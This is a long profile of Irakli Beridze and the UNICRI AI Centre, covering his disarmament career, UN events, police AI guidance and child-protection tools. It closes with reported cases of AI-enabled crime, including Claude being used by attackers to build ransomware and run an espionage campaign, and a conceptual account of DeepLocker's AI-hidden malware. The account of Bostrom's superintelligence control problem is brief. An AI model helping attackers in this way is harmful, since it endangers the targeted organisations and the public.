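# Irakli Beridze and the UNICRI Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics

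## From chemical weapons to a United Nations centre on AI

Irakli Beridze is a Georgian international civil servant who has headed the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague since it opened in 2017. The Centre is part of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), a research and training body established in 1968 and headquartered in Turin. The Centre's staff study how criminals and terrorists might misuse AI, train investigators, and write guidance on how police can use AI without violating human rights. Beridze came to AI from disarmament rather than computer science. He worked first on chemical weapons and then on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks more broadly, which partly explains why a crime institute has an AI office.

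### Disarmament and CBRN work

Beridze gave the fullest account of his early career in Launch Consulting's podcast *AI for Global Good with Guest Irakli Beridze* (2022). He said his first UN job was with the World Food Programme, helping to deliver food in war-torn parts of Georgia. He then studied political science in the United States while continuing his law studies in Georgia, and later studied international relations and technology in Finland. After that he moved to The Hague to work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

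The OPCW sends inspectors to check that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Beridze worked there on counter-terrorism, in particular the risk of chemical attacks, and on bringing countries he called "difficult" into the Convention, which binds only the states that join it. FlashIntel's *Irakli Beridze*, an aggregator's copy of a biography, gives his post as special projects officer. He probably joined in 2000. In Forbes Georgia's interview *What Does the Digital Revolution Have in Store for Us?* he said he had worked "at the UN since 2000" on disarmament and non-proliferation, and although the OPCW is not strictly a UN agency, he mentioned no earlier disarmament job.

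The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. Beridze himself is not a laureate, though his biographies are easy to misread on this point. Prism Global's profile *Irakli Beridze* describes him as a "recipient of recognition" on the award, and Global Initiative's *Irakli Beridze* has a similar line, but neither explains what the recognition was. According to Prism Global, his doctorate from the Business and Technology University is honorary. Rise of AI's conference profile *Dr. Irakli Beridze* puts "PhD" after his name without mentioning that the doctorate is honorary.

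He moved from the OPCW to UNICRI's CBRN programmes. The largest with a clear public description is the EU CBRN Centres of Excellence, which is a network of governments despite its name. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), the European Union funded the network, and the European Commission and UNICRI ran it together, with technical help from bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Health Organization and the OPCW. By 2015, more than 50 countries in eight regions had joined, and eight of them, from Morocco to the Philippines, hosted regional secretariats.

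It addressed a coordination problem. A chemical accident or a stolen radioactive source concerns many agencies, and in most countries no single agency is in charge. Each partner country therefore formed a national CBRN team, which worked with the international organisations to draft a national action plan setting out what the country wanted to achieve and which gaps it would close first. The government then adopted the plan. Georgia was the first to develop and adopt one with UNICRI's support, and later offered its experience to others.

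This work differed from what Beridze had learned at the OPCW, which is backed by a treaty and can send inspectors. UNICRI could offer a method, some expertise and European money, but a government that ignored its own plan broke no international rule. The Centre has worked in the same advisory way ever since.

According to the biography that FlashIntel repeats, Beridze also initiated the Group of Friends of CBRN Risk Mitigation and Security Governance in 2013 and coordinated its work among the missions in New York. At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal set of member states whose missions promote a subject together. By December 2015, Georgia's ambassador, Imnadze, chaired the group. Georgia by then also had the first action plan and one of the regional secretariats, and its mission gave Beridze his platform for AI.

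### The side event of 7 October 2015

On 7 October 2015, Georgia's mission and UNICRI held a side event at UN Headquarters, a non-binding discussion held alongside a UN session. It drew 130 people from more than 65 countries. Its title paired CBRN national action plans with "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence", two subjects that were not obviously related.

UNICRI's stated reason for the pairing was that an autonomous vehicle could help an attacker who had obtained a toxic or radioactive substance get it to the target. UNICRI wrote that AI and robotics therefore had "considerable appeal" for terrorists and other non-state actors. It added that the technology could change the dynamics of security more generally, and that officials should understand it before trying to govern it. Cindy Smith, UNICRI's director at the time, told the meeting that "no country, no region can advance and play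 safe in isolation".

The two invited speakers, MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, took the subject much further. Bostrom was then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had written a book on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. AI came late in the programme. Tegmark's short note *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015) lists his talk as starting almost two hours into the recording and Bostrom's twenty minutes later.

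Bostrom began with existential risk, which he defined as a risk of the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to its future. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) reports his argument that all the really big existential risks are human-made. He said people have already survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but this century will bring phenomena with no track record. His main example was superintelligence. Gizmodo reported that he told delegates such systems could plausibly become very powerful, and that the obvious ways to control them fail on closer examination. He called this the control problem. It was unsolved, and the need to have control methods ready before anyone built such a system made it worse.

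Most of his recommendations were about research. He wanted technical work on control to become a proper field that could attract leading mathematicians and computer scientists, and he wanted the people working on safety to collaborate closely with those building AI. He also asked that long-range AI projects commit to putting the common good of humanity above the interests of individuals or companies.

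Less of Tegmark's talk is on record in print. He wrote that he and Bostrom were there to speak about "how to avoid AI risk", and Gizmodo's summary is that both men expected AI could do great good and both asked how it might get out of control. The article also carries a vivid passage about machines outsmarting financial markets and manipulating leaders. That comes from a piece Tegmark had written the year before with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, and is no evidence of what he told delegates. (Gizmodo also puts the meeting on 14 October, which is the date of Tegmark's note.)

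Delegates heard two different worries in one afternoon. UNICRI was concerned that a terrorist could misuse a machine by instructing it to do harm. Bostrom's worry was a machine that nobody can instruct, which could do harm without a terrorist's involvement. Measures against the first, such as tighter security around radioactive sources, do nothing about the second. UNICRI's write-up of the day covers misuse and refers to risks from "potential future" AI, but it does not mention superintelligence or either speaker.

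Beridze isn't mentioned in that write-up either, but he told Forbes Georgia that he chaired the meeting and that the Georgian mission gave "big support" in organising it. He called it the first meeting on artificial intelligence at the UN General Assembly. On the podcast he said only that it was "probably" the first time anyone there had discussed both the near-term and the long-term consequences of AI.

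### How he presented AI to the OPCW

A year later he took the subject back to his former employer, making his case to arms-control officials in a talk in The Hague on 28 November 2016. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* by Beridze (2016), begin with the growth in military hardware, from a few drones and no ground robots in 2003 to tens of thousands of each by 2016. He organised the rest of the talk around the phrase "Risk-Benefit Duality".

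He said AI might advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals by finding the best markets for small producers, projecting disease outbreaks, designing learning plans for individual pupils, and analysing information before and after a disaster. He also told his hosts, the OPCW, that robots could carry out chemical weapons inspections in places too contaminated, too hostile or too hard to reach for its staff.

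The risks were more concrete. In April 2015 a drone carrying radioactive material had landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. Between October 2014 and February 2015 the French authorities had reported drones flying over nuclear sites at night, which led a British nuclear expert to warn that Britain's own facilities were at serious risk. These incidents make the 2015 meeting's argument about delivery look less speculative. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Beridze cited no case in which software rather than a human pilot had chosen the route or the target. Bostrom's subject remained on only one slide, as the question "An Existential Risk?"

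Beridze, then Senior Strategy and Policy Advisor, also used the talk to promote a UNICRI centre in The Hague, more than nine months before there was an agreement to host one. The centre was meant to give policy makers enough knowledge that "any resulting policies are balanced". By then he had a record of outreach that included an event at the OPCW in November 2015, a course on AI for journalists at the Clingendael Institute in The Hague in March 2016, and a second General Assembly event that October with Landon Downs of the technology company 1QBit.

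### The Centre opens

Accounts differ on when the AI programme behind the Centre began. Beridze said on the podcast that he initiated it in 2014. IISD (2017), a sustainable-development institute, gives the same year but relied on a UNICRI press release. According to his 2016 slides, UNICRI launched the programme in 2015, and UNICRI called it "new" that October. Most likely he started work on it in 2014 and UNICRI made it public the year after.

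It is less clear whether the programme was the first of its kind at the UN. Beridze and the Global Initiative biography have both called it the first within the UN agencies, while Prism Global calls it "one of the first". The weaker wording is safer, because none of these sources compares the programme with what other UN bodies were doing at the time. IISD makes a narrower claim about the Centre that followed, calling it the first UN centre for AI and robotics.

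Cindy Smith and Johan van der Werff, the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations, signed a host country agreement for the centre on 7 September 2017. IISD lists the centre's tasks as sharing knowledge, training, monitoring global developments, supporting an international network, contributing to policy and building consensus among the groups concerned. The list includes no power to regulate or inspect. UNICRI did not hold the formal celebration until 10 July 2019, at the Peace Palace in The Hague.

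The post brought Beridze into international expert groups. *Irakli Beridze*, a profile from the counter-terrorism institute ICCT, lists him as a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Artificial Intelligence Council, the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Prism Global's profile lists the same three, and Beridze told Forbes Georgia that he belonged to the UN panel. The two profiles give neither dates nor his role in each group, so they are weak evidence of how much he influenced any of them.

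Since its founding, the Centre has settled on a narrower field than the one Beridze sketched in 2016. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) defines its perspective as crime prevention, criminal justice and the rule of law. The priorities include deepfakes, facial recognition policy, cyberattacks, terrorist use of the internet, tools against child sexual abuse online, and AI in courts and prisons. Terrorist misuse of AI is still included, but neither CBRN materials nor superintelligence is named.

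### Who pays

Money may be part of the explanation. The UN's regular budget comes from mandatory dues from member states, but UNICRI depends entirely on voluntary contributions, its leadership told the UN Economic and Social Council in a briefing (UNICRI, 2025). The Council's resolution that June appealed to governments to give more, according to UNICRI's summary (2025).

The Centre can therefore run only projects that somebody is willing to fund. The Dutch foreign ministry and the city of The Hague supported its establishment. 1QBit, whose Landon Downs had appeared at Beridze's General Assembly event, and the Kay Family Foundation later signed partnerships to support it. The European Union and the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates have backed its main policing projects. When the podcast's host asked what technology executives could do to help, Beridze said the Centre wanted to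 work with them and added that "all our projects require funding".

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote in the *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (2026), "Funding choices shape institutional behaviour." He was writing about the UN system as a whole, where core and assessed funding fell from 44% of the total in 2011 to 28% in 2024. The Centre's priorities are roughly what one would expect if this also holds there, with plenty of practical work for police forces, which have ministries behind them, and little on dangers that no ministry regards as its own.

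The Centre's projects are also what one would expect of a crime institute, however it was funded. Beridze says the Centre chooses its work within UNICRI's strategic framework and in consultation with member states. In practice this is hard to separate from donors' influence, because some of the most important donors are member states. UNICRI also still does CBRN work, which has its own sponsors. Its news list for May 2026 includes CBRN training with the Emirates and a workshop on the financing of weapons proliferation with DTRA, a US defence agency. None of this shows that a funder has dictated a conclusion to the Centre. The more realistic concern is that donors' influence keeps some studies from being started.

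### Standing in 2026

UNICRI's page on the Centre still names Beridze as its head in an entry for 2026. The institute's own future is less certain. UNICRI is autonomous, and it says its Board of Trustees provides strategic direction. *Shifting Paradigms* (2025), a United Nations report from the UN80 reform drive, sets out Guterres's plan to merge UNICRI into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) so that its expertise would be part of a global network. He promised to preserve its research independence. The passage on the merger does not mention the Centre.

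In May 2026 this was still a proposal. Guterres wrote that UNICRI "would be integrated" into UNODC and expected the competent organs to decide on the plans for the UN's training and research bodies. On 3 September 2026 the General Assembly approved one of those plans, the merger of the UN System Staff College into the training institute UNITAR, as the Staff College (UNSSC) announced. UNICRI was not part of that merger, and on 30 September it presented a study of global crime trends under its own name at the UN crime congress in Abu Dhabi, as allAfrica (2026) reported.

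If the merger goes ahead, it might not solve the funding problem. UNODC announced cuts of $130 million for 2026/27, which Global Initiative attributes to reductions in US funding and in the UN's overall budget. The Centre would have a much larger parent organisation, but it might well compete with UNODC's own programmes for the same donors.

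## Police use of AI and the condition of human rights

Beridze wants police to use AI, provided they respect human rights. He argued for both points on the 2022 Launch Consulting podcast, where his main example was online child sexual abuse. He said investigators had backlogs of six months to a year or more, and that without AI such crimes "will never be solved or will be only marginally solved".

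The argument is strong for this crime. A suspect's seized devices may hold far more files than anyone can look through, and a child may still be living with the abuser before anyone examines them. Software that recognises known images, or picks out the files to open first, shortens the delay without deciding whether anyone is guilty. It is less clear that the argument applies to other police work. Predictive policing, in which software estimates where crime will happen or who might commit it, adds new suspects rather than clearing a backlog of evidence about crimes already reported or discovered.

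On human rights, Beridze said police have to get things right over the entire cycle from design to deployment, because a mistake in such a sensitive field can cause a public backlash that takes years to repair. This argument is as much practical as moral, and he probably uses it with police because it gives even a chief who cares little about privacy a reason to listen. But it depends on the public finding out what the police are doing and being free to object, so there may be no backlash where a force can keep its systems secret or the government jails its critics.

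In an interview with Global Initiative (2018), a network that studies organised crime, Beridze also said that, in principle, the Centre's work must fit within the international human rights framework or "at the very least, not breach" it. (He called this framework international humanitarian law, which is the separate law of armed conflict.) He added that countries may understand security and the right to privacy differently. That is true, but it doesn't settle what the Centre should tell a police force whose government has a very narrow idea of privacy.

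### The meetings with INTERPOL

The Centre began by bringing police forces together at a meeting it held with INTERPOL, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate, in July 2018. Beridze called it the first global meeting on AI and robotics in law enforcement. The technology on show included autonomous patrol vehicles, tools for detecting suspicious behaviour, virtual autopsies and software for tracing stolen cars. According to Beridze, many of the police officials also wanted to know how the debates about ethics applied to them.

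The two organisations presented their report of that meeting at UN Headquarters in April 2019. UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) lists the New York Police Department and the vendors Google and PredPol, a company known for predictive policing software, among the participants. The speakers discussed explainability and "putting policy before practice", so human rights were on the agenda early.

The third meeting was in 2020, and the fourth was not held until February 2024, in Singapore, where UNICRI (2024) counted more than 120 participants. UNICRI's *5th Global Meeting on Artificial Intelligence for Law Enforcement* (2025) announced the fifth for August 2025 in Curitiba, and Brazil's Federal Police helped to organise it.

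### The Toolkit

Police at these meetings said they needed practical guidance, and in November 2021 the European Commission agreed to fund it. UNICRI (2021) described police use of AI as "sensitive and controversial" and said few guidance documents were widely available. Beridze expected to launch the Toolkit at the end of 2022. INTERPOL's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* gives the publication date as June 2023, and a revised edition and a web version followed in February 2024.

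UNICRI's *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* contains seven documents and a user guide. Four of the documents are for reading: an introduction, a set of principles, a roadmap for the organisation and a technical reference book. Police fill in the other three. The readiness questionnaire covers the whole agency, including its culture, its expertise and whether it has oversight committees, while the risk questionnaire and the workbook cover a single AI system. The toolkit is based on five principles: lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance.

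INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024) covers the life cycle of an AI system. In the planning stage, the project team records which laws apply, whether the system would interfere with anyone's rights, and whether a less intrusive or simpler method would do the same job. The team also identifies whom the system would affect and how it could be misused, and considers whether to build or buy it. Then someone, preferably a colleague who did not answer the earlier questions, judges whether the project sufficiently fulfils each principle. Management signs off on "Proceed" or "Do not proceed", or names the principles that need more work. The workbook has further exercises for development, procurement and use, and a police force that later finds the system malfunctioning can return to planning or shut it down.

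### A face recognition system as an example

Suppose a police force wants software that compares faces on street cameras with photographs of wanted people. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) has 24 pairs of questions, including one pair about inaccuracy. The team scores from 1 to 5 how likely inaccuracies are to harm people, scores how serious the harm would be, and multiplies the two numbers. The first example of harm listed under this pair is wrongful arrest.

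If the team thinks wrongful arrests are possible (3) and would be severe (4), the score is 3 × 4 = 12, a high risk. If it thinks they are likely (4), the score is 4 × 4 = 16, an extreme risk. For extreme risks, the questionnaire prescribes urgent action, which can include redesigning or discontinuing the system.

A lot therefore depends on one point, and the choice of timeframe can shift it. Software that wrongly flags one face in 10,000 is very unlikely to flag any given passer-by, but if it scans 50,000 faces a day, it will produce about five false alerts. The team chooses the timeframe itself, although it is supposed to do so before it starts scoring.

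A police force that applied the method honestly might well struggle to approve live face recognition at all. INTERPOL and UNICRI advise accepting only low risks, those scoring 1 to 3. A severe harm scores at least 4 even when it is very unlikely, so better accuracy alone can never make the risk of wrongful arrest acceptable. The force would also have to make errors less damaging, for example by forbidding officers to arrest anyone on the basis of a match. If that reduced the harm to moderate (3), and errors that led to it became very unlikely (1), the score would be 3 and the force could accept this particular risk and keep monitoring it.

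But the team in charge of the project normally does the scoring, and presumably wants the project to go ahead. The team may need to consult others, and an outside audit is one of the suggested responses to a risk, but no outsider has to agree with the scores. When UNICRI launched the Toolkit, it wrote that national authorities "retain full autonomy over their AI journey".

### AI for Safer Children

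The Centre's work on child abuse best fits Beridze's argument about backlogs. The Centre runs AI for Safer Children with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates. The initiative has an online hub, open only to law enforcement, where investigators can look up AI tools and learn how to use them. Any country in the network can request free training, and the initiative also offers guidance on ethics.

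The AI for Safer Children Global Hub has grown considerably. Beridze spoke of more than 40 tools in 2022, shortly before the planned launch, and WeProtect Global Alliance's *The AI for Safer Children Global Hub* put early membership at more than 120 officers from 51 countries. By May 2026, the hub had over 100 tools and over 1,200 investigators from 128 countries, according to UNICRI's *Regional training on AI and related technologies to law enforcement from Madagascar* (2026). IntelliNews' *UAE leads fight against online child exploitation though AI innovation* repeats the Emirati ministry's separate count of over 2,600 investigators trained, from 48 countries.

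Thirty officers from Madagascar and Mauritius attended the Madagascar course in person, and more than 140 investigators joined online. The Malagasy participants said their units handle 10 to 20 reports of child abuse a day alongside other cybercrime. They practised using simple AI techniques to process reports and extract information from files. Beridze told them the goal was "not technology for its own sake" and that AI must support human judgement rather than replace it.

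All these numbers measure reach, not how many cases investigators closed or how many children they found. The closest thing to a result comes from the Emirates' state news agency. *UAE contributes to training officers involved in international operation*, its report carried by The Tribune in September 2025, said that officers from ten Latin American countries who had received the training later took part in an Argentine-led operation against online abuse. The training may have helped, but the officers' participation alone doesn't show that it did.

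It is also unclear how the skills will be used afterwards. Some of the tools that Beridze described in 2022 use face recognition, which is as useful for identifying someone at a demonstration as it is for identifying a child in a photograph. The risk questionnaire lists use of a system beyond its original purpose among the possible harms.

### AI-POL and counter-terrorism

The AI-POL programme is meant to get police to apply the Toolkit. UNICRI and INTERPOL launched it in New York on 22 November 2024 for a three-year term. In the UN press release *From Emerging Tech to Responsible AI* (2024), Beridze said it was about "fostering a culture of transparency, accountability, and trust". The European Union funds the programme. In *Remarks by Ambassador Lambrinidis at UN Side Event*, Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador to the UN, announced €6.5 million for AI-POL and CT TECH+, a counter-terrorism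 programme, and put total EU support for the two projects at €12 million since 2022. He gave no separate figure for AI-POL.

The five participating countries are Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Oman, as the EU Global Threats programme's *Opening Ceremony at the 5th Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement* (2026) confirms. UNICRI's *AI-POL* describes training for senior officers, pilot projects on public trust, and new guidance on generative AI and on AI in counter-terrorism. Each agency also assesses its own readiness. Odhran McCarthy, who works on AI at UNICRI's New York office, told the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *UNICRI* (2025) that an "early and honest self-assessment" was the first crucial step. He thought the Toolkit's most valuable part was its introductory material, which explains AI and human rights to police in their own language.

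UNICRI has promoted this work at two UN events on counter-terrorism. India and the United Arab Emirates convened the first on 10 December 2025 with UNICRI and the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. UNICRI's *Building Operational Capacities for the Use of AI in Counter-Terrorism* (2025) quotes Christophe Monier, who represents the Secretary-General on UNICRI's board, as saying that "effective operational use is responsible use". Japan and the EU joined as hosts for the second, on 1 July 2026. Beridze did not speak there. McCarthy presented the Centre's work and, according to the UN transcript, made a similar claim to Monier's but added its converse: "Effective AI is responsible AI, and responsible AI is effective AI."

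This argument makes sense as a way to persuade police to accept safeguards. A system that keeps producing false matches wastes officers' time as well as violating people's rights, and courts may throw out evidence that nobody can explain. But the argument is wrong as a general claim, because a system that reliably identifies journalists' sources is very effective for a government that wants to find them.

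### The critics' case

Ben Saul, an independent expert who serves as UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, told the July event that new technologies had already unleashed "new waves of human rights violations", often against journalists, human rights defenders and political opponents, and that there was good reason to expect the same from AI. His predecessor, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, had given a similar warning in a UN release carried by Scoop, *Alarming Misuse Of High-risk Technologies In Global Fight Against Terrorism* (2023). She said that states and companies were using the language of counter-terrorism to speed up the spread of unregulated surveillance technology.

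Several of Saul's six requirements are close to the Toolkit, including checks for human rights risks throughout a system's life, good data, explainable outputs and meaningful human control. The main disagreement is over legal force. He wants explicit law with no blanket exceptions for police or security agencies, a ban on using or exporting systems that cannot meet human rights standards, and oversight bodies that can stop violations and provide a remedy. A UN research institute cannot impose any of this, but its guidance could make matters worse if a government presented a completed workbook as a substitute for a law.

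At a Human Rights Council side event in 2026, the campaign group Privacy International discussed Saul's position paper on AI and said that counter-terrorism systems need large amounts of data about people who have done nothing wrong. It added that the systems produce probabilities, and that officials may then treat a person with a high score as a suspect. The group argued that an AI assessment cannot by itself justify reasonable suspicion. It also pointed out that many countries exempt police and intelligence agencies from data protection law, which leaves people without protection where they most need it. In an earlier submission, Privacy International said that some of the risks "cannot be adequately mitigated", and that governments should show they can comply with human rights law before they design or deploy such systems.

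Privacy International was addressing governments and did not mention UNICRI, but its argument conflicts with the Centre's approach on the burden of proof. The Centre's programmes mostly assume that police will use AI and need help doing it well, whereas Privacy International wants police to have to justify using it. The Toolkit includes a "Do not proceed" box, so the two positions are compatible in principle if police sometimes choose that option.

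Another objection concerns legitimacy. In its introduction to the 2018 interview, Global Initiative warned about the use of these technologies by "states with little concern for human rights". Human rights organisations have long criticised the United Arab Emirates for jailing peaceful dissidents. The country's interior ministry, which is responsible for policing, now appears beside the UN as a partner in protecting children, and its diplomats have co-hosted both counter-terrorism events. UNICRI's account of the partnership covers tools and training but includes no review of the ministry's own policing.

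This doesn't mean the Centre should refuse the money, because the work on child abuse is worth doing whoever pays for it. The benefit to the ministry's reputation is still a real drawback, but it would be easier to defend if the Centre published what it asks of a partner in return.

It is unclear whether Beridze has replied directly to these critics, but the Centre and its partners have partly answered them elsewhere. UNICRI warns on its page about the Centre that "legitimate actors" may misapply AI if they lack proper safeguards, so the Centre does not treat criminals as the only danger. At the launch of AI-POL, INTERPOL's Madan Oberoi called the risk of leaving police without this knowledge "unaffordable". On this view, police are buying AI anyway, and forces that don't work with the UN will learn about it from vendors. This is a good reason to train police in countries with weak laws,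 but a weaker reason to help them adopt more AI before those laws improve.

### Whether guidance changes what police do

Much of the disagreement is about whether voluntary guidance changes police behaviour. If forces that use the Toolkit drop bad systems and fix mediocre ones, the Centre is preventing harm that no treaty currently prevents, but if they complete the forms without changing their systems, it is mostly improving their paperwork.

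The evidence so far is limited. DataEthics' *New AI Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation* reported early on that 15 countries were testing the Toolkit, but did not give the results. By July 2026, four of the five AI-POL agencies had finished their self-assessments. The Nigerian police had gone furthest, with a workshop where the team presented the findings to the Inspector General. McCarthy said he could not disclose the findings, but he described the force's AI innovation as "foundational" and its understanding of responsible AI as "transitional". He did not name any system that the agencies had rejected or redesigned.

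At the same event, an officer from India's Central Bureau of Investigation said he had "clearly missed the bus" on AI before an AI-POL conference, and had since championed AI projects at his agency. Among the tools he described as now in use was a search and face recognition system that draws on national databases of financial transactions, travel, immigration and telecoms. He credited it with solving difficult cases and catching fugitives. He raised algorithmic bias, mainly as a problem of India's many languages, but didn't explain who checks the searches or how someone could challenge a wrong match. The speech was short, and he may well have left out some safeguards, but he reported that AI-POL had made him more enthusiastic about AI and mentioned no case of restraint.

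*Decoding Transparency* (2026), a study by the Centre and BI Norwegian Business School based largely on interviews with 52 experts, recommends that police disclose which AI systems they use, for what purpose and under what rules. It also cites an earlier UNICRI and INTERPOL survey in which people who trusted the authorities were more accepting of police AI, and acceptance rose when safeguards were in place. This fits Beridze's view that rights and public support go together, although a correlation between trust and acceptance cannot show that openness produces either. Respondents also consistently said they lacked information about what their local police were using. This is a problem for the backlash argument, because people can't object to systems they don't know about.

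By the same standard, AI-POL should probably publish more. There is a decent reason to keep the self-assessments private, since an agency is more likely to admit weaknesses that won't appear in the newspapers. But a summary without operational details could still show whether anything had changed.

The expected results in the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-POL* include senior officers who can make informed decisions, agencies that better understand their weaknesses, and a more aware public. Two agencies are also supposed to learn how to engage the public and "dispel common myths and misconceptions". The list has no target for wrongful arrests, upheld complaints or cancelled projects, so AI-POL could achieve everything on it without any police force changing or abandoning a system.

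## What he has said about the risks from AI

### Jobs and instability

In September 2017, a few weeks after the Netherlands agreed to host the Centre, Beridze gave an interview to the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf. According to DutchNews.nl's *UN to set up AI and robot monitoring station in The Hague* (2017), he said the biggest threat was the speed of new developments, which could cause instability if society adapted too slowly.

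The Guardian reported Beridze's warning in more alarming terms than he used. Boffey (2017), in *Robots could destabilise world through war and unemployment, says UN*, began by writing that the UN "has warned that robots could destabilise the world". Later, the article quotes Beridze as saying, "If societies do not adapt quickly enough, this can cause instability." The headline omits this condition and attributes the warning to the UN, although it came from one adviser at a research institute.

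Beridze does not mention war in his quoted remarks. Boffey raises it himself, in passages on countries developing autonomous weapons and on an open letter about "killer robots" from more than 100 technology leaders. According to DutchNews.nl, Beridze did name mass unemployment among the Centre's subjects, but the estimate that 30% of British jobs were under threat came from the consultancy PwC.

Beridze also said that the Centre's staff "certainly do not want to plead for a ban or a brake" on technology. The shortened reprint in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2017) omitted that sentence, and IBTimes UK's *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* called his remarks a "scary-as-hell warning". His remarks were in fact mild, and they are hard to test because he gave no date and no measure of how fast is fast enough.

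He discussed jobs again before an INTERPOL event in Singapore, probably in 2019. In Tech Wire Asia's *Capturing the UN's thoughts on the future of AI and robotics*, he expected automation of "a vast diversity of jobs in the coming years". He didn't think this would leave humans "out of the equation", but he agreed that there was no safety net yet for people who suddenly lost their work. A subheading in the article says that losing jobs "isn't a big risk", but those are the outlet's words.

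His interview with Forbes Georgia is undated but probably from about 2021, since he talks about lessons from the pandemic. He raised the same worry as in 2017 but made a much bolder forecast, that within 20 years robots using AI would "be able to perform almost all tasks", including construction, design and architecture. He thought AI would assist lawyers, doctors and journalists in their careers. He also named remedies that governments and the UN were looking at, including lifelong training and a universal basic income.

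### Criminal misuse

In about 2019, Beridze wrote in *UNICRI Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that the use of AI in crime and terrorism had "yet to be substantially identified". He still wanted preparation to be a priority because the technology was becoming easier to get.

He wrote most directly about deepfakes, realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. Beridze and Butcher (2019) called them a new dimension of the fake news problem in *When seeing is no longer believing*, a short article in Nature Machine Intelligence. They argued that criminal misuse of deepfakes could threaten national security, and that the response had to include both technology and governance.

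The Centre's fullest treatment of AI crime is *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNICRI released in November 2020 with Europol, the EU's police agency, and the security company Trend Micro. The credits list Beridze under "Management" and name Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira as UNICRI's two authors. But he recommended it on the Launch Consulting podcast in 2022 as an "extremely important guide" for police, so it is reasonable to read it as close to his view.

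The authors distinguished criminals who use AI as a tool from criminals who attack somebody else's AI system, for example by hacking a smart speaker. They also separated present cases, for which they required documentation, from future ones, for which there was no evidence yet. They drew on a workshop in March 2020 with cybercrime investigators, the International Criminal Court and advisers to Europol, and then went looking for AI crime themselves:

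- They wrote detection rules for three popular machine learning toolkits and searched VirusTotal, a large malware database, for malicious files that contained them. They found none.
- They searched Trend Micro's own records for malware that connected to commercial AI services such as Amazon's. Again they found none.
- They read criminal forums, where AI was still a minor topic. One seller rented out a program for defeating CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, at about $54 a week. Others advertised bots that played songs on Spotify with human-looking tastes, and a tool that could clone a voice from a five-second recording.

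The paper acknowledged that the malware searches could have missed something. The first search looked for recognisable strings of text from the toolkits, so a careful criminal could presumably have avoided detection.

Much of the technical evidence therefore came from researchers' demonstrations, of which IBM's DeepLocker is the most interesting. Malware aimed at one target normally contains a check for whether it has reached the right machine, and analysts can read that check. DeepLocker replaces it with a neural network that generates a decryption key from features such as location or a face. The key is correct only on the intended machine, and until then the harmful code stays encrypted, so an analyst can't easily tell what it does or whom it targets.

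Most of the forecasts were about new versions of existing crimes. The authors expected scammers to automate the first few emails to a victim and spend their own time on the people most likely to pay. They also expected better phishing in less widely spoken languages. GPT-3, the OpenAI text generator released that June, could write working code from a description, and they thought this might produce a new generation of attackers with little technical skill. Their scenarios for vehicles and drones were more speculative, and included criminals trapping driverless cars inside painted circles or using tiny explosive drones that recognise faces.

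They were fairly restrained about deepfakes. The firm Deeptrace had found 15,000 deepfake videos online in 2019, 96% of them pornographic. The authors suggested three reasons why criminals had not used deepfakes more: people usually exposed fakes quickly, convincing ones took skill, and older scams were easier. They expected the skill needed, at least, to decrease, and described seven scenarios, including election interference, extortion, false evidence in court and sexual images of children.

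### How the crime forecasts have turned out

Several of those deepfake scenarios have since happened. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The paper had suggested that a fake would do most damage just before an election, when there is little time to correct it. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 criminal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum.

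Fraud has grown too. The 2020 case study included a British energy firm whose chief sent about $260,000 to a caller using a cloned voice. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million, nearly a hundred times as much, after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

The forecast about unskilled attackers also looks accurate. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that someone who seemed unable to write ransomware unaided had built it with Claude and was selling it. Three months later it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Beridze had described something similar to Tech Wire Asia, saying that a human attacker has to think, eat and sleep, while an AI system can keep going and adapt as it meets new defences.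 Humans still chose the targets, though, and the group was not an ordinary criminal gang.

The car and drone scenarios have been less accurate as crime forecasts. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, a trick much like the painted circle, but they were campaigning against the cars, not committing a bank robbery.

These cases show that people commit such crimes, but not how common they are or whether AI has increased crime overall. When Coinlive asked Beridze in 2023 about the most pressing cyber dangers, he named ransomware, phishing and online child abuse. He recommended backups and staff training, and described AI mainly as a tool for investigators, not as central to the threat.

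The Centre has used synthetic video too. UNICRI's *AI-Irakli Beridze Introducing the Centre in All Six UN Languages* (2024) shows an AI-generated Beridze speaking all six, including some he doesn't know. UNICRI labelled the video as AI-generated, and the 2020 paper had listed this sort of translation among the good uses of voice synthesis, so the video isn't hypocritical.

### Existential risk and the replacement of human intellect

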